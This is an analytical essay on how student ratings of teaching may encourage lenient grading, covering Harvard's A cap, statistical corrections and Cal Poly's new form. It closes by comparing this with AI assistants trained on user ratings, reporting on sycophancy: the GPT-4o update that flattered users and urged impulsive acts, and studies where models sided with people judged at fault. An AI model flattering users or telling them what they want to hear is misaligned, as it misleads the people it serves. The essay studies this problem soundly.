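Several studies fit the prediction. Stroebe cites Moore and Trahan, who found in 1998 that untenured instructors at a medium-sized state university gave grades half a point higher than tenured ones. Morrill cites a 2024 study of the University of Kentucky by Ahn and colleagues, in which lecturers preferred to give higher grades than tenured and tenure-track professors did. These gaps could also arise because untenured staff teach different courses or are younger. Keng's study in Taiwan is more convincing because the university changed its rules, and professors who then had to earn tenure became less likely to fail students.

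Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation tied to women in insecure teaching roles* (2021) describes a study by the economists Amanda Griffith and Veronica Sovero. They expected women on short contracts to grade especially leniently, because short-term staff depend on their ratings and students tend to rate women lower. In records of more than 170,000 course enrollments between 1994 and 2005 at an unnamed American research university, they found that women gave fewer A's and more C's as their contracts became more secure.

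Men gave slightly more A's as they moved toward tenure, which does not fit the idea that insecurity makes everyone lenient. Griffith and Sovero argue that women have more to fear from ratings, which could explain a weaker response among men but not an opposite one. The data come from a single university, and women who stay long enough to get secure contracts may differ in other ways from those on short contracts.

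Students can also pressure instructors directly. In Fortune's *Bullying rates reach 68% at some colleges, on par with emergency services* (2026), Jason Walker reports that he and two colleagues surveyed 189 faculty and staff in Canada, the United States and Britain. Thirty percent said students had pressured them for a better grade, with tactics that included threats to appeal, malicious complaints, intimidation and negative online reviews. Senior faculty were more likely than younger ones to report this, so students do not seem to target mainly the people who are easiest to fire. Walker suspects that the pressure escalates when it works, but he and his colleagues did not ask whether anyone's grades had changed.

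### Harvard's explanation of its own grades

*Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, found that A's made up 24 percent of grades in 2005, 40.3 percent in 2015 and 60.2 percent in 2025. Claybaugh's office surveyed faculty who run undergraduate programs or teach large introductory courses. About half said they could not give students the grades their work had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. One said that giving those grades had felt possible only after tenure.

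Claybaugh gives ratings part of the blame. Until 2008, student volunteers ran Harvard's course evaluations, and instructors could opt out. The faculty then voted to make them compulsory, and Claybaugh writes that instructors now worry a great deal about their ratings, called "Q scores". But an internal analysis found that grades had "only a small predictive power" for these scores and that workload had none. If instructors are grading more easily to protect their ratings, they may be gaining little, which would fit Stroebe's argument about beliefs.

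Other evidence from Harvard suggests that the instructors are not simply mistaken. The Harvard Crimson (2023) quoted an earlier university report that noted a "direct correlation between expected grades and Q ratings", though the correlation could be small. *Grade Inflation* (2026), from the American Council of Trustees and Alumni (ACTA), reprints news coverage of a memo that Claybaugh sent after some faculty had begun giving fewer A's. Some had told her that their scores fell, and she assured them that reviewers look at scores alongside a course's difficulty and median grade. These reports are only anecdotes, and instructors whose scores rose had little reason to write to the dean.

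The timing also only weakly supports ratings as the main cause of rising grades. Claybaugh describes grades rising slowly in the early 2010s, continuing an older trend, then rising faster later in the decade, jumping during the year of remote teaching, and leveling off afterward. If the compulsory evaluations of 2008 had been the main cause, we might expect grades to have risen faster soon after.

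Grades by faculty rank, which Harvard College (2023) published, are more informative.

| Average grade given by | 2002–03 | 2020–21 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professors | 3.38 | 3.79 | 0.41 |
| Tenure-track professors | 3.42 | 3.83 | 0.41 |
| Instructors outside the tenure system | 3.48 | 3.81 | 0.33 |

Tenured professors have the least to fear from ratings, but the grades they gave rose as much as those given by tenure-track professors and more than those given by instructors outside the tenure system. Fear of losing a job therefore cannot directly explain most of the increase.

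Ratings could still explain some of the rise in grades indirectly. Claybaugh writes that no one wants to be an outlier, so if untenured instructors start to grade more easily, their tenured colleagues may follow. Ratings would then have affected everyone's grades, and comparing the grades given by tenured and untenured instructors would miss most of the effect.

Tenured professors also want students to choose their departments. In Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), a faculty committee wrote that many instructors felt unable to give the range of grades they thought appropriate because they feared losing enrollment. The committee called this a collective-action problem, since an instructor who grades strictly when others don't loses students to them. In the debate before the faculty voted to cap A's, some professors also said that realistic grades led to bad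 evaluations, which could hurt a bid for tenure, according to Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard This Spring, the Watchword Was Action*.

### Other reasons grades could rise

Students may deserve their higher grades. According to Harvard College's 2023 report, better teaching and higher achievement could account for the increase in A's, and it would be difficult to prove otherwise. Harvard students also reported working more outside class, 6.3 hours a week per course in spring 2025 compared with 5.55 ten years earlier.

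Nationally, however, students' preparation and study time appear to have fallen. Stroebe notes that average SAT scores fell by 5 percent between 1969 and 1993, and that full-time students spent about 40 hours a week on class and study in 1961 but 27 in 2003. Hartman (2026) writes in *A Is for Average* that some universities have found new students unprepared for college. Meanwhile, at Duke's college of arts and sciences, the grade point average needed to graduate in the top quarter of the class rose from 3.63 to 3.95 over 25 years. More students now go to college than in 1961, so average preparation could have fallen even if it improved at the most selective universities.

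Competition for enrollment is a better-supported explanation for lenient grading, since students at Duke and Cornell chose courses partly by how high the grades were. Ahn and colleagues also concluded that professors at Kentucky raised grades when few students wanted their courses and lowered them when too many did. The effect of competition is hard to separate from that of ratings, because lenient grading helps raise both enrollment and ratings. But competition also affects tenured professors, so it fits the Harvard figures better.

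Rojstaczer's related explanation is that rising tuition turned students into customers who expect a good product. Stroebe thinks this could also explain rising grades in Britain, where tuition is high by European standards.

Some of the changes at Harvard had nothing to do with winning students over. For about a decade, the college had urged faculty to remember that many students were struggling, and faculty responded by relaxing requirements. Many also replaced big exams with frequent small assignments, group projects or creative work, which produced less varied grades. Claybaugh thinks much of this was well intentioned.

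Universities may also press instructors to pass more students so that more graduate. In The College Fix's *Some professors say they're under pressure not to give F's*, Hollis Robbins, a former dean at the University of Utah, argues that turning F's into D's and D's into C's is a bigger problem than too many A's. This is one administrator's opinion, and pressure to pass students would do little to explain a rise in A's at Harvard.

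Artificial intelligence came too late to explain most of the increase. Harvard's grades had already made their biggest jump when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and they leveled off around that time. AI may still be keeping grades high now that pandemic-era leniency has faded. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether AI has raised grades at other universities.

### How much of the rise comes from ratings?

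A rough calculation shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. Suppose that ratings account for the whole gap between tenured and untenured instructors' grades, and that untenured instructors teach half of all classes. With the half-point gap that Moore and Trahan found, ratings would raise a university's average grade by 0.25 points, more than the national increase of 0.18 points that Rojstaczer found between 1991–92 and 2006–07. With Harvard's gap of 0.02 to 0.04 points in 2020–21, ratings would raise the average by only 0.01 to 0.02 points.

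Both figures could be too high or too low. Untenured instructors may grade generously for reasons unrelated to ratings, which would make the estimate too high, and tenured professors may copy them, which would make it too low. Ratings probably contribute something, especially among instructors who depend on them to keep their jobs, but these studies don't establish how much.

A better test would compare grades at universities that started using ratings in personnel decisions with grades at similar universities that had not yet done so. Among the studies of instructors' behavior, the La Crosse survey comes closest because it asked faculty what had changed after ratings began, but it had no comparison university and no grade data.

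## Can ratings be corrected, or the incentive removed?

A university that doesn't want easy grading to benefit instructors can adjust the ratings, restrict the grades or give ratings less weight. It can also change the questions on the form or the instructions above them. Each remedy deals with part of the problem, and there is little evidence on how any of them affects personnel decisions.

### Subtracting the effect of grades

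Greenwald and Gillmore thought universities could keep student ratings but remove the effect of lenient grading. To do this, a university could predict each class's rating from its size and the grades its students expect, then judge the instructor by the difference between the actual and predicted ratings.

Suppose a class rates its instructor 4.4 and has expected grades one standard deviation above average. Class ratings in the department have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If each standard deviation of grades adds 0.45 standard deviations to ratings, as in the Washington model, correcting for grades subtracts 0.18 points and moves the instructor from the 69th percentile to about the 52nd.

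Greenwald and Gillmore adjusted ratings for grades and class size in 254 Washington courses from winter 1994. About 10 percent of the courses moved up or down by more than 30 percentile points. Some courses close to the median ended up in the top tenth, and others in the bottom tenth. Greenwald and Gillmore accepted that there might be better ways to adjust.

Changes that large help only if the adjustment is about right. If the effect of grades is .20, as Marsh and Roche estimate, the instructor in the example should lose only 0.08 points and end at about the 62nd percentile. Subtracting too much would also give instructors an incentive to grade more harshly than the work deserves, as would happen if leniency adds .20 standard deviations and the university subtracts .45.

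The main objection to adjusting ratings for grades is that high grades partly reflect good teaching. Instructors who taught so well that their students earned higher grades would lose points for it, making the ratings less accurate. Most courses have no common exam, but where one exists, a university could adjust only for the part of grades that exam scores don't explain, which is how Insler and colleagues measured leniency at the Naval Academy.

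### A correction that assumes less

*Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for correcting ratings without knowing how strongly grades affect them. It assumes only that a better grade raises a student's rating at least as much as a worse one does. The effect can be negative, as when a student rates an instructor lower because of a D.

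Suppose six students rate two classes on a slider from 1 to 5. One instructor grades leniently and the other strictly. The table lists the students in order of their grades.

| Grade | Class | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Lenient | 4.5 |
| 90 | Lenient | 4.3 |
| 85 | Strict | 4.4 |
| 80 | Lenient | 3.9 |
| 75 | Strict | 4.0 |
| 70 | Strict | 3.8 |

The strict class must be at least 0.1 points better, even though the lenient class has the higher average rating, 4.23 against 4.07. The student with a 90 in the lenient class gave a 4.3, while the student with an 85 in the strict class gave a 4.4, and a 90 raises a rating at least as much as an 85 does. Comparing the students with an 80 and a 75 gives the same minimum.

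The student with an 85, in the strict class, gave a rating 0.5 points higher than the student with an 80. Some of that difference may come from the better grade, so the strict class is at most 0.5 points better.

Any gap in quality between 0.1 and 0.5 would fit these ratings exactly. The method picks 0.1, which needs the smallest pushes overall, and estimates the quality of the classes at 4.10 and 4.20, with the strict class now ahead. The true qualities in this example are 4.0 and 4.3, so the method gets the order right but underestimates the gap. With more students, there would be more pairs with similar grades, and the range of possible gaps would narrow.

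Real ratings also contain noise, such as a student's bad morning. If *y* is a student's rating, *x* the quality of the class and *b* the push from the grade, the method chooses the values of *x* and *b* that minimize

Σ(*y* − *x* − *b*)² + λΣ*b*²

while keeping the pushes in the same order as the grades. The first sum is the part of the ratings left over as noise. The second discourages the method from explaining everything by grades. When λ is close to zero, the method puts as much as it can down to grades, as in the example. When λ is very large, it ignores grades and returns the plain averages.

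To choose λ, the method pairs students in the same class who have neighboring grades and hides one rating from each pair. It estimates the pushes from the remaining ratings and keeps the λ whose estimates best predict the hidden ones.

Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the method finds the true quality of large classes when grades affect ratings and there is no noise. When there is only noise, it correctly gives the plain averages. They have no proof for ratings that contain both, which is the usual case. In simulations, the method beat plain averages when grades had a considerable effect on ratings but did worse when grades had no effect. One test used real grades from ten sections of a business statistics course at Indiana University, but simulated ratings.

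The method may also correct too little when there are few different grades. Suppose there are only A's and B's, every A adds the same amount to a rating, and every B subtracts the same amount. Without noise, the plain averages already satisfy the rule about the order of the grades' effects, so the method leaves them unchanged, however lenient one of the instructors is.

The objection about good teaching applies here too. The six ratings in the table could have come from two classes that took the same exam. If the first class scored higher because it had the better teacher, the plain averages would be right and the method would put the classes in the wrong order. The grades and ratings alone are not enough to distinguish this case from lenient grading.

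Wang and colleagues recommend using the method alongside plain averages. If both give the same ranking, a committee can be more confident in it, and if they differ, it should look for other evidence. This is sensible, but the committee must still decide the hardest cases. The method also cannot correct for bias unrelated to grades, such as bias against women.

### Harvard's cap on A's

A university can instead limit how generously instructors grade. In May 2026 Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit A's, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. From fall 2027, instructors may give A's to at most 20 percent of the undergraduates in a course, plus four more students. A class of 10 can therefore have up to 6 A's, and a class of 100 up to 24. There is no limit on A-minuses.

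The Harvard College committee that designed the cap expected it to reduce A's to about 34 percent of grades. About 60 percent of courses already met the limit. The committee didn't think urging instructors to grade more strictly would solve the collective-action problem for long. Urging did have some effect at first. The Washington Times (2026), citing Harvard's student newspaper, reported that A's fell to 53 percent of grades in fall 2025, after Claybaugh's report and before any cap.

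Student ratings came up in the final debate, on May 5. Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Set to Vote on Grade Inflation Proposal* quotes Alisha Holland, a committee member, as saying that junior faculty "quietly told us they felt relief" at having "cover to give the grades they wanted to give". Other professors argued that Harvard should deal with the harm that bad ratings do to enrollment and tenure bids before it tackled grade inflation directly.

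The cap on A's removes part of the incentive. An instructor who has reached the limit can't raise ratings by giving more A's, and students have less reason to blame the instructor for an A-minus when the college set the limit. But instructors can still raise B's to A-minuses, and research on disappointing grades suggests that this kind of leniency protects ratings most.

The four extra A's could also affect comparisons between instructors. If ratings follow grades, instructors of small seminars will gain an advantage over those who lecture to 100 students, at least when both give as many A's as they can. Harvard could reduce this problem by comparing ratings only among classes of similar size.

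The faculty also voted to award honors by students' average percentile rank within their courses instead of by grade point average. An A in a course where everyone gets an A puts a student at the 50th percentile, so easy courses will no longer help students win honors. That weakens one reason to choose lenient instructors, though students will still want A's on the transcripts that employers see.

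In a February student survey, 85 percent of respondents opposed the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. Richard Thomas, a classics professor, worried that it would make students in small classes compete instead of working together. The editorial board of The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, argued in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that a common standard doesn't require a common distribution of grades, since some advanced courses admit only very well-prepared students. The board also wrote that performance-based courses were considering stricter rubrics or dropping letter grades. Courses can avoid the cap by grading students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

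Caps can also be hard to keep. Claybaugh notes that the faculties of Princeton and Wellesley, where a cap had lowered both grades and ratings, voted to lift their limits within ten years. In Harvard College's *"A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies" Key Points for Deliberation* (2026), the committee argues that its cap is better designed because it does not limit A-minuses, applies equally to every course and makes clear who must carry it out. Harvard will review the policy after three years.

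### Asking about experience instead of effectiveness

Since 2013, California Polytechnic State University had asked students whether the instructor and the course were "educationally effective". In June 2026 its Academic Senate endorsed a committee's plan to ask about students' own experience instead (*Resolution on Student Perceptions of Learning Experience*, 2026).

The new form would cover whether the instructor treated students with respect, communicated expectations clearly and applied them consistently, and was easy to reach. It would also cover whether students could see how the parts of the course fit together, whether they felt able to take part, and whether the class responded to their needs. It would not ask how much they had learned, because students judge that badly. A standing committee still has to write the final questions.

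The committee also wants the university to report how many students chose each answer, without means or medians. That would remove the averages departments could use to rank instructors by tenths of a point. But anyone can work out an average from the counts, so the rule works only if readers choose not to.

The committee relied heavily on the statistician Philip Stark, one of the researchers on the French study of compulsory ratings. In a 2026 review that the committee quotes, Stark argues that comparing men's and women's average ratings cannot reveal bias, because men and women may teach different courses or teach differently. He argues that the comparison should instead be between the rating an instructor received and the rating the same instructor would have received for the same teaching if only their gender had been different. Stark concludes that universities should not presume ratings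 are valid or fair in any course or department without evidence from that time and place.

Stark also thinks it is impossible to adjust ratings for bias, because bias has many sources that interact in complex ways. This argument is strong for gender, because the size and even the direction of the bias differ between studies. It is weaker for grades, because most studies find that lower grades tend to reduce ratings, and Wang and colleagues' method requires only the direction of the bias.

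Stark's standard would be hard for any measure of teaching to meet, including Cal Poly's new form. The committee argues that reports of experience are less open to bias than judgments of effectiveness. This is plausible because a student knows whether an instructor answered emails but may not know whether the course was up to date. Yet Greenwald and Gillmore found that students' expected grades affected their answers about an instructor's handwriting, and the committee itself cites research in which the instructor's gender affected ratings of promptness.

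Some of the new questions also seem likely to reflect students' feelings about their grades. As Griffin's results suggest, a student disappointed by a grade could easily say that the instructor applied standards inconsistently. A university could test this by randomly giving half of each class the old questions and half the new ones, then comparing how closely each set of answers tracks grades.

The plan also tries to raise response rates, which have been around 40 percent at Cal Poly since fall 2021. Instructors would set aside 10 to 15 minutes of class and leave the room while students filled in the form on their phones. The committee cites studies in which this produced response rates of 70 to 80 percent. Of the committee's proposals, this one has the most direct evidence, and it would make any set of questions more useful.

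### Telling students about bias

Universities can also warn students about bias before they fill in the form. Peterson and colleagues tested this at Iowa State University in *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (2019). A man and a woman each taught a section of introductory biology, and another man and woman each taught a section of American politics. The researchers randomly gave students either the ordinary form or one that began with a warning about unconscious bias and the lower ratings that women and instructors of color tend to get. Students who read the warning rated the women as much as half a point higher on a 5-point scale, while the men's ratings did not change significantly.

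Half a point is more than a warning should produce if it only removes bias, since the gap between men and women in the French study was probably closer to a tenth of a point. The Iowa State students may have been unusually biased, or the warning may have led them to overcompensate. The study also had only two female instructors, so chance or something particular to them could have inflated the result.

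Boring and Philippe (2021) compared two kinds of message to students in a larger experiment at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. According to the Cal Poly committee, a general appeal to avoid gender bias had no detectable effect. A message that also described how earlier students there had rated male and female teachers raised the women's ratings without changing the men's. Most of the change came from male students, who also accounted for most of the gender gap in the earlier French data.

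This suggests that students need specific information, not just a request to be fair. Cal Poly's draft introduction falls between the two Paris messages. It tells students that research has found bias related to gender, race and accent, but gives no figures from Cal Poly. The Iowa State statement was also general and seems to have worked, so the draft may help too. Cal Poly could add its own figures once it has collected them.

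A message costs little and takes a minute to read, but these experiments concerned gender and did not test whether a warning stops students from punishing strict graders. Messages may also be less effective for written comments. The Cal Poly committee cites research by Owen, De Bruin and Wu (2024), who found that more structured questions made comments more specific and constructive but did not reduce gender bias. The committee voted five to three against removing written comments and decided to tie the comments to particular questions.

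### Giving ratings less weight

If ratings didn't affect decisions about jobs and pay, instructors would have much less reason to raise them by grading leniently. In 2018 an arbitrator, William Kaplan, ruled on a long dispute between Ryerson University in Toronto (now Toronto Metropolitan University) and its faculty association. He ordered the university to stop using student ratings to measure teaching effectiveness in promotion and tenure decisions. Stark had given expert evidence for the faculty. Kaplan accepted that students could still usefully describe their experience of a course.

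The ruling applied only to Ryerson, but critics of ratings elsewhere have often cited it. In a 2019 statement, the American Sociological Association advised universities not to use ratings as the only evidence of teaching effectiveness, and not to compare an instructor's scores with those of colleagues or the department average. It recommended combining ratings with peer observation, teaching materials and instructors' own reflections. Several other scholarly societies endorsed the statement, which is milder than Kaplan's order because it still allows ratings to be used in personnel decisions.

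*Why It Is Wrong to Use Student Evaluations of Professors* (Aloyo, 2023) makes a moral case against using ratings to measure effectiveness in personnel decisions. Aloyo argues that supervisors have a duty not to knowingly impose a wrongful risk of harm on people who have done nothing wrong and have not agreed to it. Universities break this duty, on this account, when they judge instructors by a measure of teaching that is not valid and probably discriminates against some of them. The argument is strongest where ratings decide who loses a job. But any measure will sometimes get a good teacher fired, so it also matters whether the university has a better one.

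Reducing the weight of ratings would not remove every reason for lenient grading. In Morrill's model, an instructor who wants more students gains from giving easy A's even if ratings don't matter. At some universities, students also read ratings when they choose courses, so instructors there would have to care about their scores even if tenure committees ignored them. Comparing grades at Ryerson before and after the 2018 ruling with grades at other Ontario universities would show whether the ruling made instructors stricter.

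Committees may also give a number more weight than the rules allow, since it is quicker to read than a folder of syllabi. Meanwhile, some governments are moving toward requiring ratings. Ohio's law requires them in annual reviews, which would prevent its public universities from adopting Kaplan's ruling. Cal Poly's contract with its faculty union also limits its options by requiring student evaluations for everyone who teaches.

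### The case for keeping ratings

Greenwald and Gillmore thought leniency distorted ratings but still wanted universities to collect them. They pointed out that expert observers and standardized tests cost much more, and argued that because ratings have some connection with learning, correcting them made more sense than discarding them. That argument has weakened since 1997 because newer estimates of the connection are much closer to zero.

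Their third reason holds up better. They, too, compared ratings to reports of a doctor's bedside manner, which help predict whether patients will follow the treatment and come back. Similarly, how much students like an instructor may predict whether they will do the assigned work and sign up for another course with that instructor. In Canada, Hoffmann and Oreopoulos found that students of highly rated instructors went on to take slightly more courses in the same subject, though not necessarily with the same instructor.

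Students can also report things that nobody else sees, such as whether an instructor cancels classes, returns essays two months late or humiliates people who ask questions. A serious complaint shouldn't have to wait for an end-of-term form, but many students won't complain, and a form that everyone fills in may reveal a pattern that no single student would report.

Very low ratings are useful because strict grading alone is unlikely to explain them. Even by Greenwald and Gillmore's upper estimate, switching from generous to strict grading would lower an instructor's rating by only about 0.4 points. An instructor who averages 2.5 term after term in a department where most get about 4.2 probably has some other problem. A department head could treat such a score as a reason to visit the class and talk to students, while ignoring the difference between a 4.1 and a 4.3. An article published by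 the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) cautions that a few very low scores can sharply lower the average in a small class. A low average from eight students in one term is therefore weak evidence.

The alternatives to student ratings have their own problems. Colleagues who observe a course usually see only an hour or two, often on a day the instructor has prepared for. They may also expect the instructor to review them later, which gives both sides a reason to be generous, as students and instructors have now. Teaching portfolios depend on what instructors choose to include. Judging instructors by exam scores encourages coaching, and judging them by their students' later earnings would mean waiting years to decide on a contract.

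Combining several ways of evaluating teaching helps because they have different weaknesses. Colleagues can judge whether a syllabus is out of date or an exam too easy, which students usually can't. But a colleague who visits one class probably won't notice that the instructor canceled four others.

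## Do AI systems influence their users' ratings in the same way?

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give better ratings to an assistant that agrees with them. An agreeable assistant is therefore much like a lenient grader. Ratings shape assistants much more closely than they shape teachers, but developers can test assistants in ways that universities rarely test teachers.

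### How ratings train an assistant

A company first trains a language model to predict text from a large collection of writing, then adjusts it to give people useful answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does the second part. The model learns from examples of ideal responses, then writes its own responses to many prompts. OpenAI scores these with several "reward signals", which cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, then updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

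Users can click thumbs up or thumbs down under a response. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People can't judge every response a model writes during training, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

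Ratings also influence which models the public gets. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets a small number of users try it and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use it. Like universities, the company uses ratings both as feedback and as evidence for decisions.

### Matching the parts

The two cases line up roughly as follows.

| At a university | With an AI assistant |
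|---|---|
| Instructor | Assistant |
| Student | User |
| Grades and praise for the student's work | Agreement with the user and praise for their ideas |
| Ratings on an end-of-course form | Thumbs up or down, and choices between two responses |
| What the student learns | Real benefit to the user, such as a correct answer or sound advice |
| Committee that decides on contracts and promotions | Developer that trains the model and decides whether to release it |

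The competing explanations of the correlation between grades and ratings also apply to AI systems. A user may rate an assistant highly because the answer was good or because the assistant agreed with the user. Users are often right, just as some students deserve an A, so agreement is not a problem in itself. The counterpart of lenient grading is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

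Companies also pay people to compare responses to prompts that somebody else wrote. These raters have no counterpart among students. They have no personal stake in whether the assistant agrees with the person who wrote the prompt, so they are more like colleagues who sit in on a teacher's class.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company says it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

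OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI had the data and was admitting a mistake, so its explanation deserves some weight. But it called that explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI reports no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from ratings.

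OpenAI released the update after its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it sided with the users. It later called this "the wrong call". A tenure committee faces the same kind of choice when a teacher has an average rating of 4.6 but a colleague who visited the class came away uneasy.

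In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is a little like surveying graduates about their instructors instead of current students. It would help when users later find out that the advice was bad, but users who never find out may stay satisfied.

*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe as saying that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". OpenAI defends using the data, arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right, since a thumbs-down may be more useful than a thumbs-up, just as very low student ratings are more useful to a university than high ones.

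### Do users reward agreement?

Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers compared how often 11 AI models and human advisers endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often. Two thousand of the test cases were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models still took their side in 51 percent of the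 cases.

The Decoder describes a post from someone who hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how people respond to such answers in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

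Participants rated the affirming responses about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was about half a point on a 7-point scale. They also trusted the affirming model more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. They became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read affirming ones.

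The result resembles the finding that students of highly rated instructors sometimes do worse in later courses, in that people gave better ratings to advice that left them worse prepared to deal with the problem. The imagined disputes support this interpretation better than the live chats do, because a large group of strangers had already judged the imagined person to be in the wrong. The live chats were about participants' own conflicts, where nobody had established who was at fault, so some of those who grew more confident may have had good reason to.

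The experiments also don't show whether people reward praise or punish criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In classrooms, a disappointing grade lowers ratings more reliably than a generous one raises them. If users react the same way, an assistant could get most of the benefit in ratings just by leaving out criticism, and that omission is much harder to notice than flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive while offering criticism, as a warm but strict teacher does. The *Science* experiments didn't test replies of this kind.

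Participants who were told that an AI system wrote the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person wrote it, but the reply affected both groups' judgment equally.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Users' preference for agreement would matter little if training made a model only slightly more agreeable. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how far a small preference for agreement can move a model.

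They start from a reward model that gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*). In the most common version, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. Training then looks for high-scoring responses while penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. Under ideal conditions, the result is

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) · *e*^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*

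Here *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model writes response *y*, and *π*(*y*) is the probability after training. The number *β* is the strength of the training, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user mentions a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30 percent of the time. When raters compare a response that agrees with one that corrects the mistake, 60 percent choose the one that agrees. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, so each unit of *β* multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5. If only 40 percent of raters choose the agreeing response, each unit divides the model's odds by 1.5.

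| Strength of training (*β*) | Model agrees if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Model agrees if 40% of raters prefer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

A modest preference among raters can therefore lead an AI system to agree with users, or to be honest with them, almost all the time. An instructor would be very unlikely to give everyone an A because six in ten students slightly prefer generous graders to strict ones.

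Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement, using factual questions with known answers. In each prompt, a user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

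They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The more responses the model wrote, the more often the chosen response agreed with the user, but only on prompts where the reward model favored agreement. On the others, the same procedure made the answers more accurate. So the ratings led to more accurate answers on most of these prompts. That share could differ for other reward models, and for responses that a model writes without instructions to agree or disagree.

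### Does it matter who asked the question?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreement because they like a supportive tone, or because they share the user's mistake and think a correction is wrong. If sharing the mistake matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture.

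Student ratings always come from people whose own work the instructor has judged, and a thumbs-up in ChatGPT likewise comes from the person whose work was judged. If this conjecture is right, both would be more vulnerable to bias than the judgments of paid raters. A developer could test it fairly cheaply by asking the people who wrote a set of prompts, and a separate group, to compare the same pairs of responses. A university could run a similar test by asking students from another section to rate recordings of an instructor's classes.

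*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that human preferences are to blame for sycophancy. It measures sycophancy at different points in training, using three kinds of test. The first checks whether a model abandons its answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushes back, and the second checks whether it repeats the user's opinions. The third checks for social sycophancy, which includes validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing of the problem.

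These behaviors may not have the same cause. A model could repeat users' opinions because it learned from text in which people mostly talk to others who agree with them, and give in to pushback because raters dislike stubborn assistants. If sycophancy comes partly from that text, a company could stop using ratings and still have a sycophantic assistant. Lenient grading may also be partly a habit, as the Dutch study of admission interviews suggests.

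### Students and AI tutors

Several studies have used AI systems in real courses and asked students what they thought of them. These studies come closest to connecting student evaluations of teaching with user ratings of AI systems, though none set out to test whether an AI system can get better ratings by being lenient.

In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) used AI to grade written answers in a University of Ljubljana bioinformatics course with 119 students. They randomly assigned each answer to one of eight graders: six language models, a human teaching assistant, and a teaching assistant whose comments a language model had rewritten in its own style. Students rated their satisfaction with the feedback on 1,527 answers without knowing who had graded them.

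Students who got higher marks, on a single question or on the whole assignment, tended to be more satisfied with the feedback. Poličar and colleagues mention this only to explain why they controlled for marks, and they don't report how strong the link was. As usual, the cause is also unclear, since students with good marks may be repaying the grader or may simply have done good work.

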